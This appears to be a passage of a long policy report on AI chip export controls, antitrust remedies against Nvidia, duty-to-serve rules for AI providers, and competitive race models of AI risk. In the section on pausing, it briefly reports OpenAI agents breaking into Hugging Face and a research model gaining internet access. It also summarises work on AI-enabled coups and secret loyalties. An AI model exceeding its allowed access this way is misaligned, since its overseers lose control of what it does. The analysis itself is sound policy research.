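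Prosecutors are also investigating whether someone diverted products made by Super Micro Computer. The company says it is cooperating and that Megaspeed has never been its customer. Server makers like Super Micro put Nvidia's chips into servers, which they sell to cloud companies and resellers. A smuggler can set up a company in a country with looser rules, buy servers there and ship them to China. Nvidia's sales records may show only the first buyer, so finding out where the chips ended up takes further checks.

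Nvidia plans to use a software tool called Fleet Intelligence to combat GPU smuggling. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the US, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool is free, and Nvidia is also creating a national security team, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors to check data centers in person, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

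Fleet Intelligence uses server data and measures how long messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometers away, since the message travels both ways. A chip in Singapore could reply that quickly to a server in the same city. From Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can't make it arrive faster than the fiber allows, so to make the chip appear to be in Singapore, the smuggler would have to copy its digital identity and reply from a decoy there.

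Such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from mainland China, but not to identify a building. Coverage is a bigger problem, because the tool monitors only a little over 100,000 chips. Even if each counted as three H100s, that would be about 2 percent of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated worldwide. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. A smuggler can also unplug a chip from the network, so someone has to investigate each chip that stops responding.

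### The chip provisions in the defense bill

Congress is close to writing stricter chip controls into the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control measures, and Beijing denounced the American curbs as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed the measures on December 3, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes. His was the last approval that the measures' supporters needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, who describes their terms at that point:

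| Measure | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; gives allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls |

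House Republicans then published the text of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. It would require the Commerce Department to refuse every license to export the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, according to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). It would also limit shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to half the volume that suppliers ship to US customers. The government would need complete sales figures from every supplier to enforce this limit.

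Former congressman Todd Tiahrt objects in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), arguing that lawmakers should pass a defense bill that does not harm the American AI chip industry. Others think the monitoring rules are too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a self-described non-expert, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version let the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of monitoring, including "periodic" audits, and gave it up to a year to impose the first requirement. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, because a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence.

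US export rules cover types of chips, whichever company makes them, so an American chip designer created by an antitrust case would have to follow the same rules as Nvidia.

### How each remedy would affect the controls

Most antitrust remedies would not create another chip designer. Some could interfere with tracking chips or checking customers unless the court wrote exceptions into its order.

| Remedy | Chip suppliers added | Main risk to chip controls |
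|---|---|---|
| Ban on tying chips and software | Perhaps several | Buyers might refuse tracking software |
| Fair allocation | None | Suspicious buyers might demand chips |
| Sale of stakes | None | Little |
| Blocked mergers | None, though startups may survive as rivals | Little |
| Breakup by line of business | None | Chips and tracking software could end up in different companies |
| Two competing chip designers | One | Buyers that one company refuses could try the other |

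An order against tying could bar Nvidia from making customers buy its networking equipment to get its chips. A broader order could require it to let CUDA programs run on competitors' processors, which would probably help AMD and others sell more. Most of these competitors are American companies already subject to export controls.

Opening CUDA could also help Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, because Chinese developers who use CUDA have to adapt their programs before they can switch to Huawei's processors. A court could let Nvidia withhold its software from companies under US restrictions, but anyone could read a technical standard that the court ordered Nvidia to publish. The potential benefit to Huawei is the most serious conflict between an antitrust remedy and the aims of chip controls. It has more to do with how quickly China can replace American chips than with how many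 companies there are to supervise.

A broad ban on tying could also hamper location checks. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must now join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A buyer could argue that this requirement forces it to take Nvidia's software with the chips. The order should therefore exempt software that enforces export controls, but not other features that Nvidia adds to the same package.

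Under a fair-allocation rule, Nvidia could not send a favored customer its chips first or punish a buyer for using AMD. But suppose a new cloud company in Malaysia orders 20,000 chips and won't identify its customers. Nvidia needs to be able to refuse the order on reasonable suspicion, without proving a crime. If it had to report each refusal and the reason, officials could check whether it was using security as an excuse. They could also notice when the same buyer came back under another name.

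Making Nvidia sell its stakes in cloud companies and model developers would not affect its chip business or records. It might improve Nvidia's checks on its customers, because an investor in a cloud company profits when that company gets more chips and so has less reason to ask where the chips are going.

Blocking a merger leaves the existing companies as they are. In February 2022 Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm after the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it. The US imposed its broad AI chip controls eight months later, and the failed merger did not hinder them. If the department stopped the Hugging Face purchase, Nvidia would still make the same chips for the same customers. Undoing the Groq deal could restore an independent chip designer, but only if the people Nvidia hired went back or Groq could replace them.

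A breakup could separate Nvidia's chips from its networking equipment, cloud service and models, and still leave one dominant chip designer. If one company owned the tracking software and another made the chips, each could blame the other for a failed location check. The breakup order would have to make one of them legally responsible for the checks and let it see the other's records. A court could instead create two competing chip designers, each with a license to the existing designs and software, but dividing the engineers could delay new chips.

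### Manufacturing stays concentrated

None of these remedies would break up TSMC, ASML or the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, so a new AI chip company would have to compete with Nvidia for the same factory space and memory. For the next few years, antitrust action would therefore change who sells AI chips more than how many are made.

Officials could also count chips at the factory, before any designer sells them, since TSMC knows how many it makes for each customer. But foundries can miss front companies too. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor in one of Huawei's AI accelerators, although US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company that denied doing any business with Huawei.

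Controls on manufacturing can't fully replace rules for chip designers, because some chips avoid the parts of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, made Groq's first processor on an older production process that doesn't need EUV machines, and the processor stored data on the chip instead of in high-bandwidth memory. Officials who monitored only TSMC and the three memory makers would have missed it. The processor had limits, though. It wasn't designed for training, and each chip held so little data that running a large model took hundreds of them.

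### Is one supplier easier to regulate?

Officials who deal with a single large supplier have fewer sales records to inspect and fewer tracking systems to test. When Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, one announcement covered all the overseas neoclouds it supplies. With six equally large suppliers, the government would have needed either six such decisions or a law.

More suppliers also give a smuggler more chances. If each supplier had a 20 percent chance of approving a front company that hides its Chinese owners, a smuggler who could try three suppliers in turn would succeed 49 percent of the time, assuming the suppliers check independently and don't share information. If every supplier had to report refusals to a shared government list, the second and third attempts would be much more likely to fail. A government list would also avoid the antitrust problem of competitors agreeing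 among themselves whom to refuse.

But a single supplier can make regulation easier only if it cooperates, and Nvidia has repeatedly fought stricter controls. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House backing, to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defense bill. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against his bill, and asked why Huang now claimed to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks was referring to. The $5 million would be about 0.2 percent of the $2.4 billion Nvidia still made in a single quarter from sales of less advanced chips in China.

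Splitting Nvidia would not necessarily end this lobbying. In September 2026, AMD joined Nvidia in pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defense bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). AMD is much smaller but also profits from selling chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that such companies' profit motives could override national security policy.

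The administration has had its own financial interest in chip exports. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licenses. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that the senior Democrats on two congressional committees are investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate about export controls.

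Nvidia took its recent security steps under heavy pressure. Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a two-week spy and affairs scandal that preceded his resignation. He has told lawmakers that he does not believe he shared sensitive information with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The tracking requirement came on November 30, days before senators questioned Huang about export controls. At the hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

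The US had restricted AI chips for four years by then. Nvidia could have used its customer relationships to demand tracking earlier, but waited until Congress was about to require it. This suggests that chip controls depend more on binding duties and outside audits than on keeping one company dominant. The government could manage a few American suppliers under such duties, but without them it could do little more than hope that a single dominant supplier would help.

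The government's dependence on Nvidia could also weaken antitrust enforcement. Prosecutors want its records and the Commerce Department wants its location data, so officials might hesitate to sue it. Attorney General Todd Blanche has called Nvidia a "good corporate citizen" for cooperating in the smuggling cases. There is no public evidence that this has affected the antitrust investigation. The government could reduce the risk by legally requiring Nvidia to cooperate on smuggling cases, so that it can't trade cooperation for leniency.

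### What would settle the matter

The smuggling investigations could show whether a dominant supplier polices its customers. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that 15 national security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department in November to examine whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after it had evidence they were diverting chips to China. If Nvidia's messages and sales records show that it promptly reported suspicious buyers and stopped supplying them, its size was probably useful. The argument for leaving it dominant is much weaker if it ignored warnings.

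Officials should also compare the share of each supplier's chips that goes missing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that random inspections could not find 900 of 100,000 Nvidia chips and 60 of 5,000 AMD chips. Far more Nvidia chips would be missing, but AMD's rate would be higher, at 1.2 percent against 0.9 percent. A fair comparison would have to cover the same countries and kinds of customers. If smaller suppliers consistently lost a larger share, splitting the market could make smuggling worse until they improved their checks. If the rates were similar, the number of suppliers would matter less than the quality of inspections.

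The best evidence on the CUDA remedy would come from measuring how much of Huawei's disadvantage is due to software. Engineers could run the same training job on Nvidia and Huawei chips, once with ordinary code and once after specialists had adapted the code for Huawei's chips. If adaptation closed most of the gap, opening CUDA could help China considerably. If Huawei's chips remained far slower, or Huawei still could not make enough of them, opening CUDA could give American customers more choice without weakening the controls much.

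## Can a provider that must serve everyone still refuse dangerous customers?

A nondiscrimination duty would stop cloud companies from picking their customers, but compute governance requires them to check customers and turn some away. A cloud company under both duties could face a discrimination complaint when it refuses a suspicious developer. A company can also try to hurt a rival by calling it dangerous.

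Railroads, telephone companies and banks have faced this question. In *Deplatforming*, a 2023 history of how American law handled it, Sitaraman found that the duty to serve was never absolute. Companies could refuse customers for good reasons, and courts and regulators decided which reasons were good. An AI provider that must serve everyone could therefore, in principle, still refuse dangerous customers. How well this would work depends largely on who judges the danger and how quickly someone else can correct a wrong refusal.

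### Refusals by railroads, airlines and banks

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, American railroads could refuse to carry explosives and could keep out passengers who were violent, drunk or contagious. They could not refuse people for their politics or religion, or because the staff found them disagreeable. The law also generally stopped carriers from shutting out competitors.

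Carriers sometimes had a duty to refuse service. In a 1939 Massachusetts case, a drunk streetcar passenger pushed a woman, who broke her leg. The state's highest court held that a carrier must turn away someone who is likely to injure others, and left a jury to decide whether the streetcar company had been negligent. A cloud company could face similar liability if it rented chips to a customer despite clear signs that the customer was building a weapon. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest licensing all users of clouds or models, which could allow access only to people with training. They concede that licensing could make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

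A provider can refuse one activity without refusing the customer altogether. A carrier could turn away a drunk traveler only until he was sober, but it could keep out a known thief even when he wasn't stealing. A cloud company could refuse to train a dangerous model for a customer while still hosting that customer's website and payroll. Amazon Web Services went further in January 2021, when it stopped hosting the conservative social network Parler.

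The proposed customer checks at cloud companies are modeled on those at American banks, which also report suspicious transactions to the government and refuse people on sanctions lists. Only the refusals conflict with a duty to serve everyone. A bank can usually keep an account open after reporting a suspicious transfer. Similarly, a cloud company could report a very large training run and keep serving the customer while officials investigated.

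Banks also show how screening can go wrong. Many check applicants with ChexSystems, a company that collects records of bounced checks and unpaid fees. By some accounts, a single entry can keep a person from opening an account for five years, and customers have found it nearly impossible to get errors corrected.

False alarms can outnumber real ones when few customers are dangerous. Suppose 10 of 10,000 cloud customers are dangerous, and a screening system catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags about 109 customers, and about 100 of them are harmless. If cloud providers shared those names to stop dangerous customers from trying one provider after another, each mistake could shut a harmless customer out of the market. Providers would therefore need to check each name a second time before sharing it and give customers a practical way to get off the list.

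| Service | Reason for refusal | Who decides | How the customer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early railroads | Explosives, violence, drunkenness | The railroad | Sue, or later complain to a regulator |
| Electricity | Unpaid bills | The utility | Usually a hearing before the power goes off |
| Bank accounts | Bad banking record | The bank | Dispute the record, often without success |
| Federal no-fly list | Suspected terrorism | The government | Send in evidence, without always learning the reasons |

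Customers have the weakest protection where the government cites national security. People on the no-fly list get no advance notice, and after a review the government doesn't tell them whether they are still on it. If AI refusals followed that model, a startup could lose access to compute without finding out what it would have to change.

### Rules on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It had finalized neither part by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

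The government has since added customer checks to its chip export rules. A January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to screen the people who use their chips remotely. Companies applying for export licenses must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

In 2009 the US Commerce Department concluded that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them from a data center in another country, such as Malaysia.

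A new rule narrowed the gap on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), says it wants the limits on remote access to match those on shipping chips, and that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

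An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries of such companies count too, wherever they are. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, which could perform about 2.4×10^24 operations in three months, a fortieth of a 10^26-operation training run.

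The rule adds up the chips in linked data centers, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading one training run over several networked sites. A customer might still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites for separate experiments. The license requirement also applies if a data center switches to Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

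To comply, a data center has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, so the rule brings in some identity checks without a general law on cloud customers. The rule also gives cloud companies little excuse to refuse an American rival, because a company's headquarters is fairly easy to verify. But headquarters are a poor guide to danger, since a Chinese hospital that develops cancer drugs counts toward the limit and an American company that trains a model to redesign viruses does not. To catch the American company, providers would need criteria about the work itself, which leave more room for mistakes and abuse.

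### Withdrawn and restricted models

Developers that had to serve everyone would face the same problem with access to their models. Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

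A full withdrawal treats all of a developer's customers equally, though it helps the developer's competitors. A limited release can favor some customers over others. If two companies sell software that finds security flaws and only one gets the new model, the other may lose business.

A nondiscrimination duty could still allow a developer to give hospitals and power companies early access to a new model so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. But the developer would have to treat similar applicants alike. It also could not use the model in its own security product while competitors waited, unless it could show a safety reason for the difference.

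Outsiders can't check whether the government applies its standards consistently if it keeps them secret. By mid-October, the administration had not published its framework, and Conner notes that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Officials have a good reason to issue a quick temporary order if writing a rule would leave a dangerous model available for months, but that doesn't justify keeping the standard secret four months later.

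### Who could challenge a refusal

A developer refused by a cloud company would have a weak case under current US antitrust law, which rarely makes companies deal with their rivals. Its best precedent might be a 1973 case against Otter Tail, a power company that refused to carry electricity for towns that had set up their own utilities. The Supreme Court found that Otter Tail had broken antitrust law, but said the company could refuse if carrying the power would threaten its service to the public. In *Trinko*, the 2004 Verizon decision, the court treated Otter Tail as a different case partly because the power company already sold the same service to others. Cloud companies also sell computing to the public, but the developer would still have to prove monopoly power, which no cloud company clearly has.

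Challenging the government could be even harder. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company could still claim that officials violated the Constitution, but judges often defer to the government on national security. The bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar are negotiating would improve on this by allowing appeals to federal court.

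A law that imposed a duty to serve could also let refused customers complain to a regulator. Sitaraman gives an example from 1922, when federal regulators examined a pipeline company that accepted oil only in large batches, a rule that on paper applied to everyone. The company said small batches would contaminate other oil. The regulators noted that the same interests controlled both the pipeline and its biggest customer, and rejected the excuse.

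Neither cloud companies nor officials should decide alone which customers are too dangerous to serve. A cloud company knows its customers well, but it profits from keeping a rich, dangerous customer and from cutting off a rival. Officials don't have those commercial motives, but they might punish a political opponent. A sensible division would have a public agency write the criteria for refusing service, providers apply them and an independent body hear appeals.

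### A biology startup turned away

Suppose a cloud company has a unit that uses AI to design vaccines. A competing startup wants to rent 500 H100s for a month to train a model on virus genomes. The training run would take about 5×10^23 operations, five times the reporting threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked executive order. The cloud company refuses because the model could help someone make a virus more contagious. It may be right about the danger, but it also has a commercial reason to refuse, since the startup competes with its vaccine unit.

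A reviewer would start with the criteria the cloud company published before the startup applied. If they required developers of such models to vet users and protect the trained model from theft, and the startup planned to let anyone download it, the refusal looks sound. But if the criteria said only that the company may refuse "risky biology", the company could use them to justify almost any decision.

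The criteria also need to actually relate to safety. Requiring ten years' experience would keep out nearly every startup without affecting the in-house unit, much as the batch rule kept out small oil producers.

Publishing criteria can help people evade them. Bank customers used to split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, so Congress made the splitting itself a crime. A compute law could likewise make it a crime to split training runs to stay below a threshold. Providers could publish their reasons for refusing customers while keeping their detection methods secret.

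Next, the reviewer would compare the refusal with the company's other decisions. These numbers are invented:

| Applicants for virus-related training runs | Applied | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors of the in-house unit | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Other outside customers | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| In-house unit | 5 | 0 | 0% |

A gap this large between competitors and other outside customers would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. But the competitors may have proposed riskier projects. To find out, the reviewer could remove the names from all 105 applications and ask independent biologists to judge them. If the biologists also rejected about 12 of the competitors' projects and none of the in-house ones, the company probably acted fairly.

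If they rejected three of the in-house projects, the company has been too lenient with its own team. It should then stop those three projects, but doing so would not make the startup's model safe. A nondiscrimination duty could therefore strengthen oversight by subjecting the cloud company's own team to the checks that outsiders face.

The startup also needs a quick appeal, because its money could run out during a long investigation. A law could give the reviewer two weeks to decide. Meanwhile, the cloud company would keep serving the startup's harmless work but would not start the disputed run, since a startup can survive a two-week delay and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. The reviewer would need to see confidential evidence of danger, even if the startup could not.

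The reviewer could also approve the run with conditions, for example that the startup leave out data on the most dangerous viruses and keep the finished model on the cloud company's machines. If the cloud company then quoted ten times its normal price for the extra security, the reviewer should treat that as another refusal unless the security really cost that much. A cloud company that loses an appeal should have to serve the customer, but should pay a fine only if it acted in bad faith. If it could be fined for refusing in good faith, it might accept dangerous customers to avoid the risk.

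### Testing providers with fake applications

A regulator could test whether cloud companies use safety refusals to block competitors by sending them pairs of fake applications. Each pair would describe the same borderline project, but one application would appear to come from a competitor and the other from a company in a different business. If the cloud companies refused competitors much more often, an outside body should closely review these decisions, but a lighter appeals process might be enough if they refused both equally often.

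The regulator could also test whether a duty to serve makes providers less careful. It could send 100 plainly dangerous applications before the duty took effect and 100 similar ones a year later. If providers accepted 3 the first time and 4 the second, the duty would have had little measurable effect on safety. If they accepted 15 the second time, lawmakers should widen the exceptions or give providers more legal protection for refusing in good faith.

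## Would a more competitive industry take more risks?

Antimonopoly advocates want more companies to be able to compete in AI. Many safety researchers worry that competition makes developers careless, because a company that takes time for precautions can lose to one that doesn't. If they are right, a reform that helps new developers could make accidents more likely even if it never gives a terrorist or a hostile state access to AI.

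### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow the team down.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with risk-taking |
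| s | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams settle on a safety level from which none of them would gain by moving alone:

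s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

When µ = 1 and e = 1, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. The cut also makes a disaster one point more likely if that team wins, but it wins half the time against one rival and a fifth of the time against four. Each team thus has less to lose from carelessness when it has more competitors. Two teams each cut their safety to 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50 percent, while five teams each cut it to 0.2, which makes the chance 80 percent.

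Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumptions | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1, nobody knows any capabilities | 50% | 80% |
| The same, but everyone knows all capabilities | 67% | 83% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5, nobody knows any capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| µ = 2, e = 1, nobody knows any capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5, each team knows only its own capability | 3% | 1.3% |

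In the last row, more competitors make the race safer. This is because capability matters so much that only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. In the basic case, the first rival adds the most danger. A lone team takes full precautions, and adding a second raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 percent. Going from five teams to eight raises it only from 80 to 87.5 percent. Several companies already build leading models, so on these assumptions a few more would add much less danger than the earlier ones did.

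### What the model leaves out

This account of the race assumes that the winner takes everything. But if followers can catch up as quickly and cheaply as Goldstein and Salib think, coming second may still be profitable, which would give a developer less reason to take risks to come first.

The model also leaves out government. If a regulator could make every team keep its safety at 0.9 or higher, the chance of disaster would be at most 10 percent, whether there were two teams or fifty. The number of competitors matters most when nobody can enforce a minimum standard.

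Customers and courts can also give AI companies reasons to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition can reduce spending on responsible development by making speed more valuable, but that market pressure, liability and regulation can increase it. Market pressure works best for dangers that customers can see. A bank will avoid a chatbot that gives its clients wrong balances, but it has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help strangers make a virus.

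Askell and her coauthors describe the race as a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. They list five conditions that make cooperation easier: developers trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if a rival breaks its promise, gain little from breaking their own, and all suffer if nobody cooperates.

Later models changed other assumptions. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues let developers compete over many rounds and found that those who skip precautions tend to do best when the finish is near. In a longer race, their success depends more on how likely their shortcuts are to make them lose what they have already built.

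*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, models how the price of compute affects the risk of disaster when developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Among similar developers, cheaper compute increases the danger only if extra spending improves performance faster than it improves safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often increases the danger. A government that gives compute to many developers would get none of the benefit of a single safe leader.

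### Splitting companies and adding competitors

Structural separation would not necessarily increase the number of frontier developers. If Google had to sell its cloud business, Gemini would still be one competitor. There might even be one fewer competitor if an independent Gemini ran short of money.

Cheaper access to compute is more likely to add competitors, but only if the help is very large. A program that lends a startup 5,000 chips would let it do small training runs but wouldn't make it a rival to Anthropic, with its nearly $10 billion a quarter.

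Equal access could also raise the risk without adding any teams. When all teams in the Armstrong model know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. Suppose e = 1 and a nondiscrimination duty gets the second team its chips sooner, cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.1. The leader's safety would then also fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The case for equal access therefore depends on real developers responding less strongly than the teams in the model, or on testing rules that prevent the leader from cutting its precautions.

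Separation can also affect enmity. Amazon competes with Anthropic but owns part of it, so it gains something if Anthropic wins. A ban on such stakes, which Rep. Jayapal has proposed, would remove that reason to compete less aggressively. In the basic two-team case, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50 percent. This is an argument for treating cross-ownership separately from cloud ownership, since a law could ban one without the other.

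### The dangers of a few large developers

Reducing the number of competitors also carries risks. Alford, in *AI Antitrust Enforcement Supports Consumers, National Security*, thinks healthy domestic competition will create the "proper pacing" for safe AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he is uncomfortable with how suddenly and accidentally power became concentrated in the industry, according to Angelo's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026).

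A dominant company can spend heavily to fight regulation. AI developers and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is less than 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, so the companies could afford far more.

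An OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI provided much of the money for Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections). According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), super PACs with such backers wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Public First, a competing network that supports regulation, has received money from Anthropic.

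In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used campaign finance records to find that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. He lost in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future then held back, spending $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 while reporting $34 million in cash.

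Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry therefore can't rely on money to win elections, though the threat of a $20 million campaign may still discourage a legislator from proposing a bill. After a breakup, the smaller companies could still pay into the same super PAC. But competition did help in one way, because developers that disagreed about regulation funded opposing sides.

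Concentration could also make it easier to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that someone who wants to take over a country has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace them. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, hard-to-detect secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful models. Having several developers makes exclusive access less likely, because others could use similar models to expose or resist a plot. But it also gives more executives the means to try. If five developers are each as likely to attempt a coup as a single developer would be, competition reduces the danger only if each attempt is less than a fifth as likely to succeed.

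If everyone uses the same model, a flaw in it can affect everyone at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A hidden flaw in a model that runs hospitals, banks and power companies could do more harm. Having five models limits the damage only if their flaws differ. Developers train on much of the same text and copy each other's methods, so their models may share flaws.

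### Pausing alone and together

People inside the leading companies describe the pressure in the race model. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development.

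OpenAI has slowed down alone twice. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and on August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed frontier training without live internet access and with a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds.

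These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible to stop. But they were short, and they followed visible failures that had damaged, or could have damaged, OpenAI's reputation. A company two months ahead of its closest rival would lose less than a fifth of its lead by pausing for 11 days. A better test would be a pause of many months over a danger that outsiders couldn't see, and no leading developer has taken one.

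In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety work.

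*AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that other major developers supported the call, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The second step also faces a legal problem, because it would require an agreement between competitors.

### How antitrust law treats a joint slowdown

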